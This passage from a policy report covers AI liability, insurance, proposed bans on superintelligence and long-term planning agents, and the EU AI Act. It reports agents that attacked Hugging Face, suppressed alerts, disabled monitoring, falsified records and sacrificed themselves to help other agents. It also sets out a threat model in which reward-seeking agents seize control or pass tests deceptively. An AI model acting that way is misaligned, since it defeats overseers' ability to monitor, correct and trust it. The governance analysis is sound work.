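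The law would also have to change. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to let these damages greatly exceed the victim's loss. The punitive damages are 100 times the loss in the simplified example and 200 times in the clinical trial. Weil points out that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that there are some precedents for high multiples. But part of the limit comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which a state legislature can't repeal.

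### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give liability a smaller role. In Weil's account of their argument, tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments set up proper regulation. They doubt tort law can deal with very large harms. They also worry that strict liability would hold back innovation, that courts would adapt too slowly, and that some developers would go ahead however much they stood to lose.

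Weil answers that a legislature could write the liability rules in advance, so developers wouldn't have to wait for years of court decisions. An insurer would restrain a reckless developer by refusing to cover it. Official rules are also better at spreading established precautions than at producing new ones. A developer that has to pay for every accident, even when it was careful, has a reason to fund safety research.

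The two sides also disagree about nuclear power as a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear companies must buy insurance up to a limit, and the law caps their liability there, leaving the public to bear the rest. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest this could be a model for AI. Weil thinks a cap would remove developers' incentive to take care where they need it most. Engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, so officials can require them to do it, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

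Weil argues that strict liability discourages a project only if its risks exceed its benefits. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, replies that developers don't receive all the benefits. Suppose a developer publishes a model that finds weaknesses in software. Criminals use it to do $1 billion of damage, and defenders use it to prevent $3 billion. Under strict liability, the developer might have to pay for the damage done but would get nothing for the damage prevented, so it might not publish the model. Weil would subsidise the benefits separately. That could work, but officials would have to measure the benefits of AI, which is hardly easier than measuring its risks.

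Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability can be worse than negligence at preventing harms too big for a company to pay for. Under strict liability, the company loses everything after a catastrophe however careful it was, while under negligence it might keep its money by persuading a jury that it was careful. In Ramakrishnan's example, a company with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The next table shows each programme's cost in millions of dollars, including expected losses.

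| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Cost to company under strict liability | Cost to company if a jury would excuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 10 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society, but under strict liability the company chooses the basic one, which costs it $60 million in all. If juries excuse companies that have the advanced programme, the company will buy that for $50 million, as Ramakrishnan's argument suggests. But if juries insist on the comprehensive programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it will stay with the basic one. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only if courts require less than society needs. Fear of being publicly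 found careless might push the company further, since the damage to its reputation could cost more than the award.

Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as theft, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Courts could also require less proof of causation, as they did for asbestos victims. Weil has argued that negligence law can't deal with failures nobody could have predicted or prevented, because the developer had no precaution to neglect. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model at all can be careless. These changes would bring negligence fairly close to strict liability in many cases, so the choice between them may matter less than it appears from the debate.

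The most serious objection to both is that they can discourage developers from investigating their models' dangers. A developer that investigates creates evidence for the people who will sue it, and may expose itself to punitive damages by showing that it knew. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing in AI, where the public depends on developers to discover the risks. Liability can also reward a developer for making harm harder to trace. The developer has records if criminals use its model through its website, but if they download it, a victim may never be able to prove which model they used.

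Companies in trouble might also become more reckless. A developer that probably can't pay for an accident it has caused has little left to lose, and might rush to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Legislators could reduce these problems by imposing extra damages on developers that failed to look for harm, report it or hire independent auditors. They could also make the directors of such a company personally liable if a catastrophe occurred. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any penalties after the event would be enough. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet appeared, but now calls for regulators or independent experts with legal power to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

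Weil also accepts that the government may need to help protect models from foreign spies and to regulate open release directly. Liability does little about election interference, or about a company whose published research makes its rivals hurry. But Weil opposes letting regulation replace liability, and wants any new statute to state that people can still sue. Ball would instead protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they chose to meet a private certifying body's standards. That might lead more developers to adopt the standards, but it would remove the incentive to exceed them.

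### When can insurers act as regulators?

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company whose losses are covered has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by inspecting customers, charging risky ones more and refusing to cover those who ignore safety rules. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

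Insurers are best at preventing rare, very large accidents that injure people other than the insured company's customers. Insurance against catastrophic spills, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced pollution, while insurance against frequent small spills sometimes seems to have increased it. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give much more attention to policies above about $100 million, because one bad loss on such a policy could hurt their results for the year. A few AI developers with enormous policies would probably get a lot of attention.

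Other features of AI make the insurer's job harder. Insurers have struggled with risks that involve criminals, whose tactics change, and with injuries that appear decades after the cause. They can also save money by helping customers avoid blame instead of accidents, as some cyber insurers have done. For this reason Trout prefers clear, strict liability. If a developer must pay whether or not it was careful, lawyers have less to argue about, and preventing the harm becomes the better investment. Ramakrishnan's comparison of the two rules omits this point in Weil's favor.

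Nobody has data on past AI catastrophes, so insurers would have to set their prices by studying how one might happen. Trout finds that insurers have done this fairly well for dangers they had thought about, including nuclear accidents, but badly for the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and business closures during Covid-19, which they hadn't foreseen. They often refuse to cover a new catastrophic risk once they recognise it. Terrorism insurance became unaffordable after the 2001 attacks, and nobody would insure the first nuclear plants until the government stepped in.

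Trout therefore wants a law requiring a few major developers to buy insurance. The insurance should cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and its limits should be very high. A broad requirement with low limits would mostly produce paperwork about routine accidents. Trout would like one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which belongs to the companies it insures. The law would also forbid pure captives, insurers that a single company owns to cover itself.

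A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would give each developer a reason to watch the others, since they would all pay for any one company's accident. It would also have engineers who understood the technology. But its owners would be competitors with a common interest in cheap premiums and easy rules, and five or ten companies together still couldn't pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe.

Governments could insure the remaining risk. In an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposed making the state the insurer of last resort. Developers would have to join the scheme and pay a fee based on how much risk they created, which officials would estimate by surveying experts. In the simplified example, the fee for the $10 trillion catastrophe would be $1 billion. The scheme has an advantage over punitive damages because the developer would pay in advance, so it wouldn't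 depend on a smaller accident happening first. But officials would have to estimate the risk without a failure to examine, and a developer could reasonably object to paying $1 billion based on a survey.

Taxpayers would also take on the risk that the fee was too low. Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the state already backs private insurers in nuclear power and compensates people injured by vaccines. But vaccines and clean energy clearly benefit the public, and it is harder to justify using public money to protect AI companies from the cost of harm caused by their own products.

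### Harm across borders

Liability works only if a court can make somebody pay. If a developer in one country harms people in another, the victims may win their case at home but be unable to collect because the developer has no assets there. Strict liability could also drive developers abroad, just as strict regulation could. Weil suggests treaties requiring countries to enforce each other's judgments, but admits that the most useful one, between the United States and China, may not be feasible. Governments are also largely immune from lawsuits, so liability would have little effect if a state took over its leading AI companies.

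Many liability cases would be complicated even between friendly countries. Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, patients can probably sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes them anything or which country's law applies. Pooled compensation funds, like those for nuclear accidents, would help patients in countries with weak courts or few insurers. Tran doubts that rival governments will agree on such a fund soon and doesn't propose a specific design.

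A country acting alone could require foreign developers to buy insurance from a local company before they sell their models there. Its courts could then order the insurer to pay. But, like regulation, this would not reach a developer that sold nothing in the country.

### A model bill and a lawsuit

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a model bill that any American state could adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines this as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths, injuries and damage can add up over twelve months, so the bill would cover a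 series of smaller accidents that California's SB 53 leaves out.

A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that its model had acted unexpectedly, and couldn't use contracts to shift liability to its customers. Victims could collect full damages from any developer that had helped build the model, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others. Anyone who released an open-weight model would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions. Unaffiliated companies that only used a frontier model would be exempt from the Act, but not from other laws.

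The Future of Life Institute's bill adopts only one of Weil's three measures. It has no insurance requirement and no punitive damages for near misses, so it doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. At $10 million per death, a hundred deaths would cost about $1 billion, which a large developer could pay, but damages beyond the company's value would add no further deterrence. Weil's scheme would make developers pay heavily for small accidents that pointed to a large risk, while the bill would leave those accidents to existing law. The drafting also needs work, because the rule on open-weight models applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never properly defines.

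On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under existing state laws over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. One concerns public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers a whole community, and the other forbids unfair, unlawful or deceptive business practices, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions.

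The state wants court orders more than compensation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that it has asked for civil penalties, changes in how OpenAI works, and the surrender of profits from the risky practices. OpenAI responded that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The allegations are unproven, and *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026), published a week after the filing, mentioned no hearing or ruling.

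The suit somewhat supports Dickinson's view that general law can deal with new technology, since California needed no AI statute to bring it. It also suggests that Weil's warning shots are fairly common, because according to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the suit came four months after the attack, and if a judge orders better safeguards, the court will have to supervise them much as a regulator would.

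The dispute over evidence fits Ramakrishnan's argument well. California Attorney General Bonta complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. But his case also draws on problems that OpenAI chose to reveal. Boone notes that it cites the company's October report that agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to publish less, unless the law requires everyone to report such problems.

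## When would banning or halting development be justified?

Audits, safety cases and lawsuits depend on someone discovering that a system is dangerous while there is still time to act. Cohen and colleagues argue that nobody can safely discover this about long-term planning agents, AI systems that would choose actions to serve distant goals far more effectively than people can. They conclude that the law should forbid developers to build such agents.

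### The argument from untestable systems

The simplest case is an agent that developers train with reinforcement learning to maximize its reward. People control the reward and may at some point withhold it, so an agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to take that control from them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent receives one unit of reward a day and tries to maximise its total over 10,000 days, but expects its owners to replace it after 1,000 days. If it cooperates, it collects 1,000 units. If it tries to seize control of the reward, it collects 10,000 units when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, so trying is better if the chance of success exceeds 10%. An agent that looked only 100 days ahead would collect 100 units by cooperating, and could not get more even if it were certain to seize control.

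Cohen and colleagues think long-term planning agents have the same incentive whether or not they work for reward. People who can switch an agent off or redirect it can stop it from reaching almost any distant goal. But the agent will act on the incentive only "if it has the opportunity", so a dangerous agent may behave just like a weak one until it sees a real chance to act.

Cohen and colleagues explain that testers face a dilemma because they can learn whether an agent would escape control only by letting it try. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape could itself cause the disaster, but a capable agent may recognise a harmless test and behave well. Longer tests don't solve the problem. As Osogami notes, an agent could behave well until a date by which it expects to be in use, or misbehave only when nobody is watching.

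The value of a test depends on how often a dangerous agent would pass it. Officials might see a 20% chance that an agent would try to escape, and give it a test that a safe agent always passes. If a dangerous agent would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 1%. If a dangerous agent would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 19%, and officials who then licensed the agent would know hardly more about the danger than they did before the test.

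Since officials can't safely measure the dangerous ability, Cohen and colleagues would infer it from the resources used to train the system. In a passage that Osogami quotes, they would treat an agent as dangerously capable if its developer had "trained [it] with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". Osogami adds that they don't specify how much is enough, and that training compute is the only specific criterion they suggest. The ban would cover only agents that both meet this test and plan over long periods, so a very large model that didn't plan over long periods and a small agent that planned a company's deliveries would both remain legal.

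They would also impose mandatory reporting and production controls on the resources needed to build the forbidden agents. These controls would probably have to cover finished foundation models as well as chips, because a developer can further train an existing model for a small fraction of its original cost, and that might be enough to turn a legal system into an illegal one.

### Does the argument fit today's systems?

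Two of the premises depend on how developers train a system. The first is that the system consistently pursues reward or some other goal. Developers of chatbots begin by training a model to predict text, which gives it no reward to protect. They later use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. This doesn't mean the model will care about the reward itself, just as a child whose parents praise honesty may grow up to value honesty rather than praise.

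The evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports this premise. Models often cheat for a better score, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But some of those agents ruined their own chances of passing to help the others. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a message from one of them: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that wanted only its own reward would have gained nothing by the sacrifice, so these agents were not the simple reward maximisers of the example. However, an agent that will sacrifice itself for a group isn't obviously easier to control.

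The second premise is that the system plans over a long period. METR's 27-hour time horizon doesn't establish this, because it measures how long a task would take a person, not how far ahead a model plans. The agents at Hugging Face were pursuing a score they would receive at the end of a single test. Models' poor results on tasks that need judgment also suggest that they don't yet plan much better than people in ordinary affairs. However, if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in less than two years.

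Developers could train models on short tasks and avoid rewarding results that arrive months later. Cohen and colleagues' ban would encourage this, but demand from customers who want an agent to finish a long project by itself gives developers a reason to train for longer-term results.

The evidence on whether testing fails is mixed. Models have learned to distinguish safety tests from ordinary use, as the argument predicts. Yet much of the worst known misbehaviour of 2026 happened during tests, and investigators could study it afterwards by reading the agents' chains of thought. Some agents in the OpenAI incident falsified records of their actions, but investigators found examples of this falsification. Still, according to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

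Cohen and colleagues could accept all of this, because their claim is about more capable agents. As agents got better at hiding their intentions, developers would see less misbehaviour, just as they would if they had solved the problem. A ban that applied only after a test had caught an agent hiding its intentions would therefore be useless against the agents that hid them best.

One weakness of the argument is that it concerns only tests of behaviour. If researchers could read an agent's goals directly from its inner workings, they wouldn't need to tempt it to misbehave, and the case for a ban would largely disappear. Nobody can do this reliably yet, which justifies not building the most capable planning agents now, but not a permanent ban.

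### A narrow ban, a conditional halt and a general ban

Bengio and colleagues' plan to license exceptionally capable systems, and to halt their development if necessary, is more flexible than a ban because a developer could proceed once it had shown that the risks were within set limits. Bengio also co-wrote Cohen and colleagues' article, and the two positions are compatible, because a developer would never get a licence for a long-term planning agent if nobody could show that it was safe. But a ban would prohibit such agents in advance, so officials would not have to refuse each application while a company insisted that its latest tests looked excellent.

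Other proposals cover far more than planning agents. An open letter in 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. In March 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* quoted the statement. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safety legislation.

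On September 23, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. The bill counts AI as superintelligence if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power and then do so (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

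The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

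| Proposal | What developers could not build | What would lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Long-term planning agents with enough resources behind them to be dangerous | Passing tests would not be enough |
| Bengio and colleagues | Exceptionally capable systems, when government halts them or refuses a licence | Developer shows that the risks are within set limits |
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
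| Sanders and Casar, ban | Superintelligence, and systems with listed warning signs | A new act of Congress |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | A staffed department with rules in force |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and compares them with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

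Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

Cohen and colleagues' argument supports only part of this bill. The bill would forbid a system that outperforms people in most fields even if it pursued no long-term goal. Its first definition would miss an agent that excels at strategy but falls short of people in most other domains. To apply the second definition to that agent, officials would have to know that it could disempower humanity, which they can't safely test.

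### Where to draw the line

The bill's drafters tried to solve this problem by listing early warning signs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, examines the bill's wording. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics, and a system needs only one to be banned. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

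Sanders and Casar have said that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would outlaw existing models. It also forbids possession, so someone who kept a downloaded copy of one at home might be breaking the law. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Small changes in the definition of superintelligence can also affect which systems a ban covers. The sponsors' summary of September 3 covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its model Astra the same day. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human reasoning. The summary's wording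 might therefore have covered a product that had just gone on sale. The bill's text requires a system to exceed human performance, which leaves more room to argue about whether it covers Astra and its successors.

A supporter could reply that laws often use rough lines, and that a rough line is better than none if the alternative is extinction. A rough line works for a regulator who can exempt harmless systems, but much less well for a jury deciding whether to send an engineer to prison for 20 years. Legislators could let the regulator use the broad list of warning signs as grounds for an investigation, and reserve criminal penalties for conduct that an engineer can recognise in advance, such as training an agent above a stated amount of compute without permission.

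Officials can check the line Cohen and colleagues draw by looking at a developer's plans and computers, which is an advantage. But it isn't sharp either. A coding agent already plans over several hours, so the law would have to state how long is too long. Training compute also doesn't measure the ability a model gains from reasoning for longer.

### What society would give up

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, calls a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and has expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs. That answer is only partly convincing. Narrow tools can do a lot for medicine, but an agent that could run a research programme for years might do much more, and Cohen and colleagues would forbid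 such an agent.

The loss to society from a ban would depend heavily on how long it lasted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and accepts that a pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers continue work on narrow tools and on systems well below the frontier. They could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had enough control over those systems.

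This is close to Bengio and colleagues' proposal, and Marcus thinks it would give companies an incentive to meet a high standard. A permanent ban would weaken that incentive, since few companies would pay for research into controlling something they could never sell. However, the same incentive would lead companies to press for a lower standard or present weak evidence as strong. If Cohen and colleagues are right, an authority should not accept good behaviour in tests as the main evidence that a long-term planning agent meets the standard.

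### If other countries continue

Marcus also calls a unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which assumes the winner would control the superintelligence it had built.

A simple example shows when that assumption matters. Two rival countries can each build a system that might escape control. If one escapes, each country loses 100 units. If only one country builds a system and keeps control of it, that country gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build and both keep control, neither gains anything. The next table gives country A's expected result when each system has a 5% or a 20% chance of escaping, independently of the other.

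| Who builds | Result for A at 5% risk | Result for A at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | +4.5 | −12 |
| Only B | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both | −9.75 | −36 |

If the risk of losing control is 5%, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. Both countries would still prefer that neither built, so they need an agreement, and a country that imposed a ban alone would be worse off. At a risk of 20%, A does better by not building, whether or not B builds, so a unilateral ban is sensible. A's best choice changes at a risk of about 10%. But if winning or losing the race were worth 50 units instead of 10, A would have reason to match a rival's programme at any risk below 50%. People who disagree about unilateral bans may therefore disagree about the chance of losing control, or about how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a catastrophe.

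Arbel and colleagues argue that a society that develops AI slowly can always speed up later. This is a good defence of a pause that every country observes, but a weaker one if a rival uses the time to gain a lasting military advantage.

An international agreement would remove much of this difficulty. The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements banning superintelligence worldwide, and to use measures such as export controls to prevent its development abroad. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Pinsent Masons reports that some British lawmakers want a similar ban, and that the campaign group ControlAI says it is also working with legislators in other countries.

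Some company leaders want the agreement to come first. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would also pause. The next month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office. But if every government waits for the others, nobody will pause. A legislature could pass a ban that takes effect when named countries adopt an equivalent one, which would at least show them the offer was serious.

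Such a deal would also need inspections. Inspectors could count chips and measure the electricity that large data centres use, much as nuclear inspectors count missiles, but they couldn't easily tell from outside whether a computer was training a chatbot or a long-term planning agent. A treaty might therefore have to limit large training runs of every kind, which would give up more benefits than the narrow ban Cohen and colleagues want. Such a treaty would do little about agents that someone could make cheaply from existing models.

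None of this helps if a leader doesn't want an agreement. Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, the same week he hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington.

### Who would hold the power?

To enforce a ban, officials would have to inspect data centres, read companies' research plans and prosecute people who hid their work. Sanders and Casar's department would also decide which companies received charters, and officials could use that power to favour political allies. A few chartered companies might come to control the whole industry. Marcus warns that authoritarians would be able to "play games with the rules" because AI's abilities are hard to measure. Governments could also manipulate when the pause ends. A government hostile to AI companies could prolong it by leaving the department short of staff, while a friendly one could fill the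 posts quickly and approve weak rules.

Sanders replies that without a law, the decisions would fall to "a handful of Big Tech CEOs", whom voters can't remove. An AI system that had escaped human control would be even harder to remove. A flat ban also gives officials less power to abuse than a licensing scheme does, because they have no permits to sell or withhold. The bill gives officials discretion mostly over systems below superintelligence, for which the department would judge plans, models and warning signs case by case.

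Legislators could limit the danger by making the department publish its reasons and letting companies appeal to a court. They should also apply the ban to the government's own laboratories. If the armed forces were exempt, only the state could lawfully build a system that was banned because nobody could control it.

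## How did the European Union and Britain respond?

The European Union has made several of the milder academic proposals binding, through a law that its drafters first designed for other problems. Britain's government promised binding rules in 2024 but had not passed them by December 2026. Neither has banned long-term planning agents or required a licence to build frontier AI.

### From uses to models

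The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. It didn't mention models that have no single purpose, such as one that can write essays, computer code and job rejection letters.

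The Council, where national governments negotiate, at first tried to keep general-purpose AI systems out of the EU's AI Act. In November 2021 its Slovenian presidency proposed that selling such a system should not by itself bring it under the Act, and that whoever adapted it to a high-risk use should be responsible. But in December 2022 the Council agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should meet a version of the high-risk requirements if people could use their systems for high-risk purposes. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding, in good faith, all high-risk uses in its instructions. Rules with this exemption would have done little about extreme risks, because terrorists would ignore the instructions.

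The European Parliament went further in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. It added an article on "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers had introduced in 2021. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts in testing, and register their models. They would also have to ensure an appropriate level of "corrigibility", which in alignment research means that people can correct a system or shut it down without resistance. These duties would apply to every foundation model, whatever its size.

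In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties, and argued that the risks came from applications of AI rather than from the technology itself. Arbel and colleagues hold the opposite view. France and Germany also had their own developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

Negotiators settled on two tiers that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Providers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, have further safety duties. Recital 110 of the final Act also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a concern absent from the 2021 draft.

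The Act still works like a product law. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies it to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer that never sells its model there may have no duties under the Act.

### What developers have to do

Alder, the invented company from the earlier example, would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model would exceed the compute threshold. It would not need permission to continue training. Article 55 of the Act would require it to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Alder would also have to report serious incidents without undue delay and protect both the model and the computers that hold it.

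Those duties are closer to principles than rules. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail in three chapters. Under its safety and security chapter, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research in the main list, but the final version treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk.

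Under the Code, a developer describes levels of risk in advance, usually by what a model can do, and decides which levels it will accept. It adds a safety margin and may proceed only if the model stays within the acceptable range. Otherwise it must strengthen its safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. By the time the model goes on sale, the developer has to send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail. This is similar to a safety case combined with if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to set the limits, but the Code leaves that mostly to the developer.

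The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so no deadline would have applied during the nearly two weeks that OpenAI took to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

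Signing the Code is voluntary. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went far beyond the Act, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Signing doesn't guarantee that a company is complying. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they give no presumption of conformity.

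### What the EU left out

| Academic proposal | What the EU has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of large projects | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | Any need for permission to train |
| Outside audits | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Auditors on site from the start of development |
| Safety cases | A report justifying the developer's decision | Limits set by government; approval before release |
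| Licences and orders to halt | Power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Licences; a clear power to stop training |
| Strict liability and insurance | Strict liability for defective software | Compulsory insurance; punitive damages for near misses |
| Ban on long-term planning agents | Long-term planning treated as a possible source of risk | The ban |

The lack of licensing mainly affects the burden of proof. Alder has to explain why it considers its model safe, but it can start selling it without waiting for a response. The Commission can order new safeguards only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, so Alder can keep selling the model if tests are inconclusive.

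The liability rules come from a separate directive on defective products, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026. It explicitly covers software, and victims have to prove a defect but not carelessness. The Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Influence or resemblance?

The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues may have influenced the Act's second tier. Both use training compute as a filter and require risk assessments and incident reports, and the white paper appeared in July 2023, five months before negotiators reached their deal. But similar ideas were circulating among governments and companies, and Recital 110 attributes its concern about control only to "international approaches". The two articles in *Science* came out after the deal, although an early version of Bengio and colleagues'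 article had circulated in the autumn of 2023.

Some academic influence on the law's scope is easier to document. Parliament's draft defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, which follows the Stanford researchers' wording almost exactly. The Future of Life Institute asked for rules on general-purpose systems in its response to the Commission's 2021 consultation. In April 2023, over 50 researchers and organisations, including Timnit Gebru, urged legislators not to exempt these systems, largely out of concern about present harms such as discrimination. Pressure for the model rules therefore came partly from people who reject the argument about extreme risk.

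Academics had the most direct influence on the Code. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk, and Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. Rishi Bommasani, who had helped write the critique based on marginal risk, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts and revised them after comments from about 1,000 participants, including the companies. People who had made the academic case therefore helped write the rules, though their roles don't establish who was responsible for a particular clause.

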